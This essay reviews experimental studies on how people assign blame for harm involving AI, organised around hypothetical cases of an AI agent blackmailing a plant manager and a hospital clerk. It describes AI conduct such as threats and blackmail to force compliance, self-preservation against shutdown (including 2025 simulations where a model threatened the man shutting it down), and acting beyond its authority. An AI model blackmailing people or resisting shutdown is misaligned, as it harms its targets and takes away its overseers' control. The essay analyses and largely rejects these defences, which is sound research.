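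How a robot words its reasons seems to affect how well people understand it and how far they trust it. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) compared three kinds of answers to questions about a robot's choices, such as why it had not left a store while holding everything. The kind of answer accounted for about 25% of the variation in how well participants understood what the robot meant, and 12% of the variation in how far they trusted it to follow norms. The answers the researchers had developed were easier to understand than both alternatives, but their advantage in trust over one alternative narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .060). The experiment compared explanations only with each other and measured trust rather than blame, so it doesn't show that a justification reduces blame.

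Other results suggest that a machine's reasons make little difference. In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors*, a robot explained morally ambiguous behavior by saying that it served the robot itself, helped others, or was good, logical or normal. When participants watched the robot on video, the explanation had no significant effect on their moral judgments or trust. When the robot was in the room, participants held it less responsible for behavior related to liberty and oppression if it said the behavior was normal. This is the kind of behavior closest to coercion, but the result was an exception among many comparisons and could be due to chance.

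People may also doubt a reason from a machine that would sound natural from a person. Andrew Vonasch and his coauthors studied an offer that seemed too generous, a cookie that came with two dollars. The human or robot explained the offer by saying it had eaten cookies with friends. Participants found this implausible from the robot, which made them trust it less and suspect hidden risks or bad intentions. Observers could similarly disbelieve and distrust an agent that says it threatened the manager because it "couldn't live with" the workers' deaths.

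The agent could instead admit that it did wrong. In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) had a small humanoid robot tell the story of the runaway mining train as its own experience. It said it had not flipped the switch, and four miners had died. In one version, the robot reported this flatly. In the other, it looked down, its eyes turned blue, and it said it felt guilty and ashamed. The researchers showed videos of the robot to 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people, and another 106 people in the Netherlands met it in a laboratory.

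In all three studies, participants attributed more agency and experience to the remorseful robot than to the matter-of-fact one. Blame for the deaths was low in both online studies, averaging 3.13 out of 7 among the Americans and 2.59 among the Dutch. In their main analyses, Lee and colleagues found no reliable link between blame and how much mind participants saw in the robot. Among the Americans, agreement with the robot's decision seemed to matter more. Those who would have flipped the switch blamed the robot more (3.01) than those who would not (2.18).

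Both robots admitted what they had done, so the studies can't show whether an admission lowers blame. Testing this would require a robot that denied its part in the deaths or didn't mention it. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf) compared a robot's apology with denial and compensation. People felt more discomfort when the robot denied a failure, though discomfort with a denial is not the same as blame for the original act.

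### Preventing a greater harm

The best justification for the agent at the plant is that its threat protected the workers. The strike experiments suggest that people can accept such reasoning from a machine, since most participants wanted the AI to launch the strike even at the risk of killing a child. But people may still blame someone for an act they consider permissible. In the original mining study, *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) found that people generally thought a human was permitted to sacrifice one miner to save four, but blamed him more for doing so than for doing nothing.

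Blame may also depend on who gets hurt. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (2023) reports eight experiments about rescue decisions. People judged a robot more favorably for saving one innocent victim of an accident than for saving two people who had caused it. When all the victims were equally innocent or equally culpable, people judged the robot more favorably for saving two. Observers may therefore tolerate a threat against the manager, who created the danger, more readily than the same threat against an innocent clerk with access to the reactor controls. But the experiments concerned whom to rescue, and an observer could think the manager deserves less protection without thinking it acceptable for a machine to blackmail him.

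The most serious objection is that the agent had other options. It could have called the safety officer, warned the night shift, or refused to pass on the order. Blackmail is much harder to justify if a phone call would have worked. The agent had only two options in the strike and mining stories, so participants never had to ask whether it had overlooked a better one. Observers of a real threat would ask this almost immediately. If the agent wrongly but reasonably believed that nobody else could act in time, it would have an excuse rather than a justification.

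### Enforcing a rule

The agent might also say that it was only enforcing plant rules, which forbid running a reactor with a broken valve. This justification relies on the authority of the rule instead of the agent's own estimate of the danger.

People seem more comfortable with AI systems that apply rules than with ones that make moral decisions. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, asked participants about companies that used either an AI or a human to check that the company met ethical standards, for example on forced labor. In the first study, 259 participants were somewhat more willing to buy shoes from the company with the AI (4.88 versus 4.53 on a seven-point scale). The difference was larger in a study of 299 people about a bank, which combined ratings of how appropriate the checking was and how willing participants were to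 bank there (5.24 versus 4.21). Participants also suspected the AI less of ulterior motives (3.02 versus 4.36), which statistically explained part of its advantage.

Nyilasy and colleagues then told some participants that the AI or human had previously put financial gain ahead of ethics. They expected this to remove the AI's small advantage, but willingness to buy fell by about 1.4 points for the AI and 1.3 for the human, leaving the gap almost unchanged. An AI can evidently lose people's confidence about as easily as a human can, and a record of using private information against people might have a similar effect.

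In the last study, 302 people used a slider to say whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical results, with 100 meaning a strong preference for the AI. The average was 46.9 when the job was to apply existing rules and 34.5 when it was to decide what the rules should be. Participants found the AI more acceptable for applying rules, but even then they showed no clear preference for either the AI or the human, since 46.9 is close to 50 given how widely the answers varied.

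None of these AI systems threatened anyone, and buying shoes from a company is very different from excusing blackmail. A safety rule may allow the agent to report the broken valve, and perhaps to warn the manager that it will, but it doesn't allow the agent to use his expense claims to force him to comply. A company can reasonably want its rules enforced and still object to an agent inventing its own penalties.

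### Preserving itself

Suppose the reactor could also destroy the agent's servers, and the agent says it was protecting itself. Self-defense against an unjust attack usually justifies a human's actions, but a person who harms an innocent bystander to save his own life has at most an excuse. The self-defense claim is even weaker in the 2025 blackmail simulations, where the model threatened a man who was about to shut it down, because a company is normally entitled to turn off its own software.

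In *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020), participants watched 16 videos of people abusing a human or a robot. They considered the abuse about equally immoral in both cases, but when the victim fought back, they judged the robot's reaction more harshly than the human's. This suggests that people who object to cruelty toward a robot may still not accept its right to defend itself. The finding may not apply to blackmail, though, because physically resisting a beating is different from threatening to reveal someone's secrets.

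Carro and Lagnado offer weaker evidence about self-interest. In their bank story, participants blamed the AI about equally whether it stole to gain influence or because its user wanted money. If self-interest were a good defense for an AI, participants should have blamed it less when it stole to gain influence. But influence is a less sympathetic goal than survival, which they did not ask about.

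The main objection to this defense is that the agent may have nothing to lose that would make people sympathize with it as they do with a frightened human. The survey in the previous section found that people think AI systems have very little capacity for pleasure or pain. Someone who believes an AI can suffer would have more reason to accept the excuse, just as people accept duress as an excuse for giving in to a threat. But the excuse still wouldn't give the AI a right to stop its owner from shutting it down.

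### Following instructions or training

"I was told to do it" is usually an excuse, because the speaker admits the act was wrong but attributes the decision to someone else. In the strike experiments it worked more like a justification, since the pilot's commanders had the authority to approve the launch. An operator who tells an agent to blackmail the plant manager has no authority to approve blackmail.

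Observers blame an AI less when it followed orders, as the bank story showed. Carro and Lagnado contrast that result with a study by Cheung and colleagues in which one human gave an order and another carried it out. People generally saw the human who carried it out as the main cause of the harm. Carro and Lagnado suggest this is because a person can refuse an order.

This may seem to contradict the strike experiments, where following orders reduced blame less for the machines than for the pilot. People might think the pilot chose to obey and had a good reason to, but see the bank AI as a tool that had no real choice. A machine that seems independent, like the autonomous drone, would have neither excuse. An agent therefore can't easily claim both that it carefully weighed the manager's order and that it only did what its operator said.

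Training is a weaker excuse than an instruction. It may explain why the agent tends to make threats, but it doesn't show that the agent had to make a particular one. A person's upbringing can explain cruelty in the same way, and people rarely accept it as a complete excuse. The strongest objection is that training lies behind everything an AI model does, so if it excused one threat, it would excuse them all. Anyone who accepts that has concluded that blame doesn't apply to the agent at all. No experiment appears to have tested how observers respond when an AI cites its training as an excuse for a threat.

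### Whether the agent's defense is evidence

A language model can write any of these defenses in seconds, and it could write an equally fluent one if it had made the threat for a different reason. Observers can therefore learn little about what led to the threat from how well the defense is written. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar problem with Mythos 5, whose invalid arguments about its target all favored continuing the attack.

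The agent's own account matters less for a justification than for an excuse. Engineers can inspect the valve, and the plant's records will show whether a safety officer was on duty. If the workers were in danger and nothing else would have saved them, an observer could conclude that the threat was permissible even if the agent had another motive. An excuse such as an honest mistake depends on what the agent believed at the time, which is harder to check. Logs from before the threat are better evidence of those beliefs than a statement the agent writes after people have begun to criticize it.

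Some people judge an AI's argument separately from the AI itself. *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of human and AI advisers on ethical military decisions, found that participants often distrusted the AI's moral reasoning even when its advice matched their own view. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others may be easier to persuade, as the commenters who sided with MJ Rathbun seem to have been.

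A defense can also add to the pressure. If the agent tells the manager about the workers' families before he decides, it gives him a moral reason to cancel the order, but it also makes the threat harder to resist. If it publishes the same message, it may turn his colleagues against him, even if every word is true. Observers should be especially suspicious when the agent sends its defense along with the demand, or offers to stop criticizing the manager once he complies.

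Researchers can test an agent's stated reason in ways that are rarely possible with a human. They can recreate the situation in a simulation with the valve repaired and see whether the agent still makes the threat. If it does, concern for the workers can't be the whole explanation. They can also add a safety officer who answers the phone. If the agent calls the officer instead of threatening the manager, that is some evidence for its claim that it had no alternative the first time, unless it has noticed that it is being tested.

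## How the person who gives in to an AI is judged

When a threat works, observers also judge the person who gave in. Suppose an AI agent blackmails the hospital clerk, and she sends it the patient's file to stop it from publishing her intimate photographs. Observers might excuse her less than if a human had made the same threat, but nobody appears to have tested this. The closest experiments concern people who give in to human threats and people who follow an AI's instructions or advice.

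### Duress

Duress is the excuse that someone did wrong under threat. In *R. v. Ryan* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada limited it to people who realistically had no choice but to commit the crime.

For duress to excuse a crime in Canada, someone must have threatened the accused or another person with death or bodily harm, and the accused must reasonably have believed the threat. She must have had no safe way out, and the harm she did must be in proportion to the harm she feared. The threat must also have been made to get her to commit the crime. Nicole Ryan's husband had threatened to kill her and their daughter, and she agreed to pay a hit man, who was really an undercover police officer, to kill him. The court ruled out duress because her husband had not made his threats to get her to commit a crime.

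The Crown Prosecution Service's *Defences* (2018), a guide for prosecutors in England and Wales, describes similar rules. Only threats of death or serious injury have succeeded as a basis for duress, and no threat excuses murder. Defendants can also lose the defense if they had a chance to go to the police. The clerk would have no defense of duress, because the agent threatened only to humiliate her.

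Ordinary observers can be more lenient than a court, though they are likely to ask similar questions. The clerk faced serious harm, but she may have been able to go to her managers or the police. Exposing a patient's medical history could also be as bad as the exposure she feared.

The law is less clear on whether it matters that the threat came from a machine. A court that requires the threat to have a purpose would have to decide whether an AI agent can have one. It would not have to decide this to assess the target's beliefs. Under a jury direction suggested by Australia's Judicial Commission of NSW, a genuine fear of death or serious injury counts even if the danger was not real, so an agent that could not carry out its threat might still give someone an excuse. English courts also recognize "duress of circumstances", which covers dangers other than another person's threats. A driver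 can use it if he drove recklessly to escape death or serious injury.

### Whether the person wanted to do it anyway

In *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005) studied how people judge a man whom hijackers force to kill. In their scenario, Bill has discovered that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. On the flight home, hijackers hand Bill a pistol with one bullet and order him to shoot Frank, and he does.

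The researchers varied how much choice Bill had. In one version, troops had surrounded the plane, the three hijackers were nervous and distracted, and Bill thought he might be able to fight back. In another, eight hijackers pointed four machine guns at him and said they would kill him, Frank and 10 other passengers if he refused. In a third, they injected him with a drug that took away his control over his body. The researchers also varied what Bill wanted. Either he had decided during the vacation to kill Frank and felt no reluctance, or he had decided to forgive Frank and was horrified by the order.

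The table shows how responsible students considered Bill for Frank's death, on a seven-point scale.

| What Bill wanted | Some chance to resist | No realistic chance | Drugged |
|---|---|---|---|
| To kill Frank | 5.49 | 4.81 | 3.25 |
| Not to kill Frank | 4.38 | 3.11 | 2.25 |

Participants held Bill less responsible when he had less choice, but at every level of choice they held him more responsible if he wanted Frank dead. A separate group rated his responsibility at 6.44 when he killed Frank with no hijackers involved. With eight hijackers, his rating was more than 3 points lower than that if he didn't want Frank dead, and less than 2 points lower if he did.

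The experiments were small, with 72 students in the first and 48 in the second, the only one to include the drug. The willing Bill had also planned a murder before anyone threatened him, so participants may have been judging his plan or his character as well as his desire. He may not count as coerced, because Nozick's last condition requires the target to act partly to avoid the threatened consequence, and this Bill saw a chance to kill his wife's lover and get away with it.

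Observers would probably also look for signs that the clerk wanted to send the file, such as an old quarrel with the patient. They might look harder if an AI sent the threat, because someone who can't believe that a message from software frightened her may conclude that she had another motive.

### When an AI gives the order

In their third study, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles in their bank-hacking story, so that the AI gave the instruction and Henry Brown did the hacking. Each of 160 new participants read one of two versions. In one, a "rogue" AI told Brown to make money by infiltrating accounts at the bank. In the other, the AI told him only to make money quickly, and he decided on his own to hack the accounts. The table compares mean blame in these versions with mean blame in the original ones, in which Brown gave the instruction.

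| Instruction | Who gave it | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the bank | Human | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Hack the bank | AI | 86.5 | 57.2 |
| Make money | Human | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Make money | AI | 93.8 | 25.3 |

When the instruction named the crime, participants blamed Brown equally whether he gave the order or carried it out. When the instruction was only to make money, they mostly blamed whoever chose the crime, but blamed Brown about 20 points more for choosing it than they blamed the AI for the same choice.

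Being ordered to hack the bank lowered Brown's blame by only about 7 points compared with choosing the crime himself, whereas the same order lowered the AI's blame by 26 points. Carro and Lagnado suggest that a human who complies when free to refuse may seem to share the intention behind the order.

However, the AI only instructed Brown and never threatened him. Participants read nothing to suggest that he was afraid or would lose anything by refusing. As *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out, people often expect even subordinates to question or override illegal orders, and Brown was not the AI's subordinate. One would expect high scores for a man with no excuse, so his scores are little evidence of how people would judge him if the AI had threatened his family.

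Carro and Lagnado also did not test a version in which a human told Brown to hack the bank, so we cannot tell whether an order from an AI excuses a person less than an order from another human. Perhaps neither would have reduced his blame much.

The difference between the two versions has a parallel in English law. The Crown Prosecution Service cites the case of Cole, who robbed several building societies after a loan shark threatened him and his girlfriend with serious violence unless he repaid a debt. The Court of Appeal refused him the defense of duress because the loan shark had demanded money but had not told him to commit a crime. The clerk would similarly have a weaker excuse if the agent had demanded money and she had decided to raise it by selling the file.

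### When an AI gives advice

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, by Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, compares human and AI influence using real money. In the first stage, 60 people chose between two options. The selfish one gave them 100 points, worth £4, and gave nothing to a carbon-offset charity. The generous one gave them 60 points and the charity 40. Before choosing, some of them read advice, written by a person or by the language model GPT-4, that encouraged one of the two options.

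The observers, a representative sample of 633 Americans, learned what kind of advice a decision-maker had received and what he or she chose, but did not read the advice. For each combination of advice and choice, they had 70 points and could spend up to 20 to punish the decision-maker, who lost three points for each point spent. The researchers then carried out one of these decisions for a randomly chosen tenth of the observers, so punishing could cost an observer real money.

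Observers spent an average of 5.41 points to punish a selfish choice made without advice. They spent about a point less if the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, whether from a human (4.35) or an AI (4.33). They spent more if the decision-maker had ignored generous advice, again with no reliable difference between human (6.21) and AI (6.03). The study was large enough to give convincing evidence that punishment after selfish advice was nearly equal for human and AI advisors, because the 95% confidence interval allows a difference of only about a third of a point in either direction.

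Observers also divided responsibility on a slider from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the advisor's). When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human advisor and 35.7 for an AI. Observers therefore saw people who followed human advice as slightly less responsible than people who followed AI advice, but punished both equally. The difference may have been too small to change how much observers paid to punish. The measures also differed, because observers weighed the advisor against the decision-maker on the slider but could punish only the decision-maker.

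The researchers suggest that the gap in responsibility may exist because an AI seems less capable of "true coercion", but their own data give reason to doubt this. The gap was just as large when people followed generous advice (37.5 for a human advisor and 35.0 for an AI), even though giving to charity needs no excuse. Observers may have given an AI advisor slightly less responsibility for any outcome, good or bad. The researchers did not ask how much pressure the advice created. They had also told observers that the AI worked by predicting the next word, like predictive text on a phone, which does not make it sound forceful. An agent that has found the clerk's photographs and written to her about them would probably seem more forceful.

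### Whether victims of AI threats will get less excuse

These findings could still support an argument that people will be harder on someone who gives in to an AI:

1. Observers excuse a wrongdoer more when they think she was under more pressure.
2. Observers think an AI puts people under less pressure than a human who makes the same demand.
3. Nothing else about an AI's threat makes up for this difference.
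4. So observers will excuse someone who gives in to an AI's threat less than someone who gives in to the same threat from a human.

The hijacking experiments support the first premise, since observers held Bill less responsible as his choices narrowed. But his desires affected their judgments as well as the pressure he was under. Observers could also find an AI's threat just as frightening as a human's but easier to escape, if they assume that someone can switch the agent off or complain to the company. That would support the same conclusion for a different reason, but only when the target could reach someone in charge, and Scott Shambaugh did not know who was running MJ Rathbun.

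The second premise is the weakest. Some of the support for it comes from studies of AI supervisors at work. *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions* reports four experiments, with 1,701 participants, in which people were more likely to follow unethical instructions from a human supervisor than from an AI. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found that people were also less likely to follow moral advice from an AI. They worried less about being judged by an AI supervisor, and they complied more when the AI seemed more humanlike. If an AI is easier to disobey, observers may expect the clerk to have disobeyed it.

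But threats work differently from advice and instructions. People follow a supervisor's instructions partly because of the supervisor's authority and their fear of disapproval, both of which may well be missing when the instructions come from an AI. A threat works because of what will happen if the target refuses. Even if the clerk doesn't care what the agent thinks of her, her photographs will be just as public as if a human had published them. Some observers might even consider the AI harder to resist, because a human blackmailer might take pity on her or back down for fear of prison. These workplace studies also measured what people did under pressure, which may differ from what observers think they should have done.

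Even if an AI has no intentions and so can't really coerce anyone, it doesn't follow that the person who gives in to it deserves less excuse. Under English law, someone who drives recklessly to escape death can have a defense even if nobody intended to make them drive that way. An observer who thinks of the AI as a dangerous machine could excuse the person who gives in for the same reason.

The third premise is also uncertain. Many people dislike machines making moral decisions, and they may be especially sympathetic to someone coerced by one. A supporter of the argument could reply that observers who won't blame the AI will blame the clerk instead. Woolfolk and colleagues found little sign of such a trade-off between humans. In their first experiment, ratings of Bill's responsibility and the hijackers' were almost unrelated (r = −0.11). A broader measure of Bill's blameworthiness tended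 to fall as the hijackers' responsibility rose, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.24). Hijackers are obvious targets for blame, though, and the trade-off might be stronger if observers think the coercer can't be at fault.

The conclusion is therefore plausible when the threat is vague or the agent seems easy to ignore. It is much less plausible when the agent clearly can carry out its threat and the target has nobody to turn to. Even a real difference in blame might not change how people treat the victim, since observers in the advice experiment assigned responsibility differently but punished equally.

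### An experiment that would test the argument

Researchers could tell everyone the same story about the clerk but vary whether the sender is a human or an AI and whether the message contains a threat. In the versions without a threat, the sender would only instruct her to send the file. Everyone who reads a version with a threat would learn that the sender has the photographs and can publish them.

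The versions without a threat matter because people might blame someone more for obeying an AI than for obeying a human even when neither makes a threat. Suppose participants give the clerk 75 points of blame for following a human's instruction and 90 for following an AI's, and a threat lowers these scores to 35 and 50. They blame her more in the AI case, but the threat lowers her blame by 40 points in both. The results would support the argument only if the AI's threat lowered her blame by less than the human's did, for example from 90 to 70.

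Participants should also rate how likely the sender was to carry out the threat, whether the clerk had a reasonable way out, and whether she wanted to send the file anyway. If the AI's threat excuses her less only among people who consider it less credible or easier to escape, they are responding to how much danger she was in. If it excuses her less even among people who consider the two threats equally serious, the sender's identity itself affects how they judge her.

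A story can't involve real punishment, but researchers could adapt the advice experiment to include a small real threat. The human or AI would tell the decision-maker to take the selfish option or lose 50 points. Observers would then decide how much of their own money to spend on punishing those who gave in.

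## How blame moves to developers, deployers and operators

When an AI agent blackmails someone, observers can blame the company that built it, the company that offers it for use (if that is a different one), and the person who set it running. These parties may not have wanted a threat, but observers can still blame them for failing to prevent it. How much observers blame them depends on when observers consider the people behind the agent, and on whether blaming the agent reduces the blame they place on those people. Most of the evidence comes from stories about hacked bank accounts, crashes and runaway trains, not threats.

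### Adding a developer to the story

In their fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story about Henry Brown and the bank. They analyzed ratings from 159 people, each of whom read one of two versions. In one, Brown ordered the AI to hack the bank. The developer's security tests had shown that the AI could identify banking infrastructure and suggest ways to attack it, but the developer released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the other, Brown asked only for money. The developer had not tested the AI properly, and experts said that the developer could have anticipated the failure with proper tests. Brown went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, although the developer expected users to watch it continuously.

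| Brown's request | Developer's conduct | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Blame: developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the bank | Ignored its test results | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| Make money | Failed to test properly | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

In both versions, participants blamed the developer more than the AI, even though the developer was further from the theft. They blamed Brown more than the developer only when he had ordered the crime.

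Participants blamed the developer about equally for ignoring its test results and for skipping the tests, and the 4-point difference was not statistically reliable. But they rated the developer much better able to foresee the harm when it had seen the results (80.8) than when it had not (61.7). Under the path model, this extra knowledge may matter little, because a company that could and should have tested its product has no good excuse for not knowing.

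However, Brown also acted differently in the two versions. Ignoring a warning may well seem worse than failing to look for one, but the developer that ignored its tests appeared alongside a criminal user, who may have drawn some of the blame. To separate the two effects, Carro and Lagnado would need to pair each kind of developer with each kind of request.

The developer's presence also seems to have reduced the blame Brown received. When he asked only for money, participants gave him 49.7 points of blame in the second study, which had no developer, and 36.4 in this one. The AI's score fell only from 73.7 to 68.5, which was not a reliable change. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects only how people judge the other humans.

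The data don't fully support that conclusion. The drop in Brown's blame was barely significant (p = .044), and his score did not fall significantly more than the AI's. The stories also differed in other ways. In the second study, Brown wanted the money for a political campaign, a detail missing from the story with the developer. The first study also left it out, and participants there gave him 45 points, so the developer may have lowered his blame by closer to 9 points than 13. But leaving the AI unsupervised should have made him look worse, which could have hidden part of the developer's effect.

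One possible reason for the drop is that mentioning the developer made Brown seem replaceable. Participants rated the likelihood of the theft without him at 41.0 in the second study and 57.4 when the story included the developer. Someone who learns that a poorly tested AI is on the market may think that another user's harmless request would eventually have triggered the same behavior. But participants also thought Brown was replaceable when he ordered the hacking (58.8) and still blamed him heavily, so seeming replaceable may reduce blame only for people who have done little wrong.

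Carro and Lagnado see these results as evidence against a responsibility gap, because participants still held humans responsible when the AI itself had chosen the crime. But the developer in both versions was plainly negligent. A harder case would have a developer that tested carefully and a user who supervised closely. Even then, high blame scores would show only that observers blamed someone, and a philosopher who believes in responsibility gaps could reply that the blame was undeserved.

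### Splitting the AI into parts

AI agents often combine components from different companies. MJ Rathbun, for example, used a language model through OpenClaw. Carro and Lagnado's fifth study, with about 160 participants, similarly divided the AI in the bank story into two parts. A language model interpreted Brown's request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" retrieved customers' credentials and transferred the money.

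When Brown asked only for money, participants gave the tool 79.3 points of blame, the language model 69.9 and Brown 28.2. When he ordered the hacking, they gave him 92.9 and the tool and the language model slightly under 50 each. The tool's higher score in the first case fits the tendency to blame whoever is closest to the harm, although the gap between the tool and the language model was modest.

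People blamed the AI about as much when it was split into two parts. The two parts received an average blame rating of 74.6, compared with 73.7 for the undivided AI in the second study. Carro and Lagnado report that the AI's rating as a cause fell from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the rating for the language model alone. The average for both parts is 73.5.

Participants, by contrast, blamed Brown over 20 points less than in the second study, even though the new story added no human. This makes it less likely that only another person can reduce the blame a user receives. Perhaps a longer chain of events makes the user seem more distant from the harm. The added technical detail may also have made the AI seem more capable of acting without him.

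When an AI agent makes a threat, observers might pay more attention to the language model than to the tool it uses, the reverse of the bank story. The tool in that story broke into accounts, but an email program that sends a blackmail letter only delivers what the model wrote. More attention to the model would probably also mean more attention to the company that trained it.

### Making human design visible

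The developers in the bank story had done something wrong, but Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested whether simply mentioning a machine's programmers changes how observers judge the machine. In August 2025, they gave 1,002 American adults the runaway mine train dilemma, in which diverting the train kills one miner but saves four. Participants judged a repairman, a repair robot, a robot that the company's engineers had programmed, or the engineers themselves. Those who judged the engineers said whether it was permissible to program the robot to divert the train, and whether the engineers should do so.

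| Who participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Diverting is what should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants did not judge the repairman and the robot significantly differently, but they were less willing to accept the sacrifice when the story mentioned the engineers. About 9 percentage points fewer considered it permissible for the programmed robot to divert the train than for the robot alone, and about 10 points fewer thought it should. For the engineers, the drop was 13 points on whether the train should be diverted, while the 8-point drop on permissibility was not quite significant (p = .053).

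The comparisons with the repairman are weaker, because only the difference in permissibility between him and the programmed robot was clearly significant (p = .027). The results therefore support the claim that mentioning engineers changes how people judge a robot more strongly than the claim that people hold engineers to a stricter standard than other humans.

Participants also explained their answers, and Chen and Xie used a language model to classify the reasoning. The model labeled 17.3% of explanations about the robot and 26.7% of those about the engineers as mainly rule-based, meaning that they treated some acts as wrong even if those acts save more lives. Reasoning based on outcomes was still the most common kind for all four. Chen and Xie did not plan this analysis in advance and treat it as tentative.

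They offer two explanations. Programming a robot to sacrifice someone sets a standing policy, which may seem worse than a single decision made in an emergency. Alternatively, mentioning the engineers may remind people that someone chose to let a machine decide. The written answers offer some support for the second explanation, because 12.4% of those about the programmed robot included the objection that robots lack moral agency, compared with 7.6% of those about the robot alone.

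Participants presumably knew that people program robots, so the extra sentence mostly drew their attention to something they could have worked out. News coverage could have the same effect by naming the engineers behind an AI agent. But Chen and Xie measured what people considered permissible rather than how they assigned blame, and people often blame someone for an act they would permit.

"Programmed" is also a poor description of how a language model learns to behave. Chen and Xie did not say whether their engineers wrote explicit rules or trained the robot on data, and they acknowledge that explicit rules may seem more deliberate. Observers might therefore judge a developer less strictly if its model learned blackmail from stories on the internet than if an engineer had written a rule telling it to blackmail people.

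Harm might also draw attention to an agent's developer. Observers might be more likely to see an AI agent as its developer's property after it blackmails someone than after it schedules a meeting, and those who do might expect the developer to answer for it, although owning an agent is not the same as being at fault for what it does.

### Blame for companies, designers and supervisors

When the wrongdoer is human, people also look for others to blame, such as an employer. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do this more when a machine causes the harm. In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, they told 2,647 people about a crash at a busy intersection, in which either a human taxi driver or a self-driving car hit another car and injured its driver. Participants received evidence about matters such as whether the taxi driver or self-driving car intended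 the crash or tried to prevent it. They then rated everyone involved on separate 100-point scales.

By the end, participants blamed the self-driving car and the human driver about equally. But they gave the taxi company 68.4 points when the car drove itself and only 34.8 when it employed a human driver. The self-driving car's manufacturer received 65.7 and its programmer 70.9, compared with 21.1 for the human driver's instructor. Participants also blamed the injured person slightly more when the other car was self-driving (26.3 versus 20.9).

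Programmers and driving instructors are not entirely comparable, because a programmer has far more control over a car than an instructor has over a former pupil. The taxi company is a better comparison, since it put a vehicle on the road in both cases. The company's score suggests that observers hold a deployer much more responsible for a machine than for an employee, although they may also have assumed the company had chosen an unsafe technology.

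*In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract, examines how supervision affects responsibility. In the study's story, an AI system at a hospital wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

The first experiment, with 260 people, compared three arrangements. The nurse had to approve the AI's decisions, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Ratings differed little between the first two arrangements. Removing the nurse's control greatly changed the ratings for the nurse (d above 1.39) and considerably changed those for the IT staff and the board (d above 0.73). The AI's rating stayed about the same in all three.

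The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied the quality of the design. A system counted as well designed if it reliably responded to the reasons that the people involved would consider morally decisive, and if at least one person understood its abilities, limits and likely effects. When the system did not meet these conditions, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but their ratings of the nurse and the AI did not reliably change. Participants apparently did not think bad design excused the person operating the system.

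These hospital results differ from Carro and Lagnado's, in which a developer's negligence seemed to reduce the user's blame. This may be because the nurse had a professional duty to the patient, while Brown was an ordinary user who had made a vague request. An operator with a clear duty to supervise may find it harder to pass blame to the company that built the agent.

### Whether blame is a fixed sum

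If observers have a fixed amount of blame to assign, a developer benefits when they blame its AI. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested whether people who see more of a mind in an AI blame it more and the humans behind it less.

In the first of Joo's three studies, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labeled Black people as gorillas. They rated how much of a mind the AI had and divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each additional point on the seven-point mind scale was associated with about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 less for the company. The programmer's and government's shares did not reliably change. These correlations don't show that seeing a mind in the AI caused the shift.

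In the second study, Joo made some participants more likely to see a mind in the AI by describing it as a person. One version of a story about vaccine distribution called the AI Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and coffee and had a dog, and the other version left this description out. The 163 participants rated each party's fault on a separate seven-point scale. Those who read the description blamed the AI about two-thirds of a point more, but did not blame the company or anyone else less. Blame for the other parties tended to rise, though not reliably.

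The third study again asked participants to divide 100% of the blame. All 101 participants read a story in which an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some read a plain description of the AI, while others read one that called it Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar and could make intentional decisions. Those who read about Tony assigned a larger share to the AI and a smaller share to the company. But both results relied on one-tailed tests (p = .04 and p = .045), which can detect a difference in only one direction. Neither would have been significant in an ordinary two-tailed test. Joo also had not predicted which of the humans or organizations would receive less blame.

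The way participants answered could account for much of the difference between these studies. Suppose an observer rates everyone separately and blames the AI more after learning that it has a mind, without changing her view of anyone else:

| | Developer | Operator | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame if the AI seems like a tool | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Share of the total | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Blame if the AI seems to have a mind | 80 | 40 | 80 |
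| Share of the total | 40% | 20% | 40% |

The developer's share falls by 10 percentage points, but the observer thinks no better of the developer. The AI's larger share need not come out of the company's, though, so Joo's results may still show something about whom people excuse first. Joo suggests that companies benefit because their role is less clear than a programmer's. The company may also have had more responsibility to lose, because even in the studies where its share fell, participants held it more responsible than the AI.

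Joo suggests instead that the separate scales in the second study may have made it harder for participants to distinguish between the parties' roles. If so, the scales might have hidden a real drop in blame for the company. The studies also used different stories, and the third explained what each party had done, including that the company had complied with government policies. A better test would give everyone the same story and randomly assign them either to divide 100% of the blame among the parties or to rate each party separately. Researchers could then convert the separate ratings into shares. If the company's share fell by the same amount in both groups, arithmetic would be enough to explain the result.

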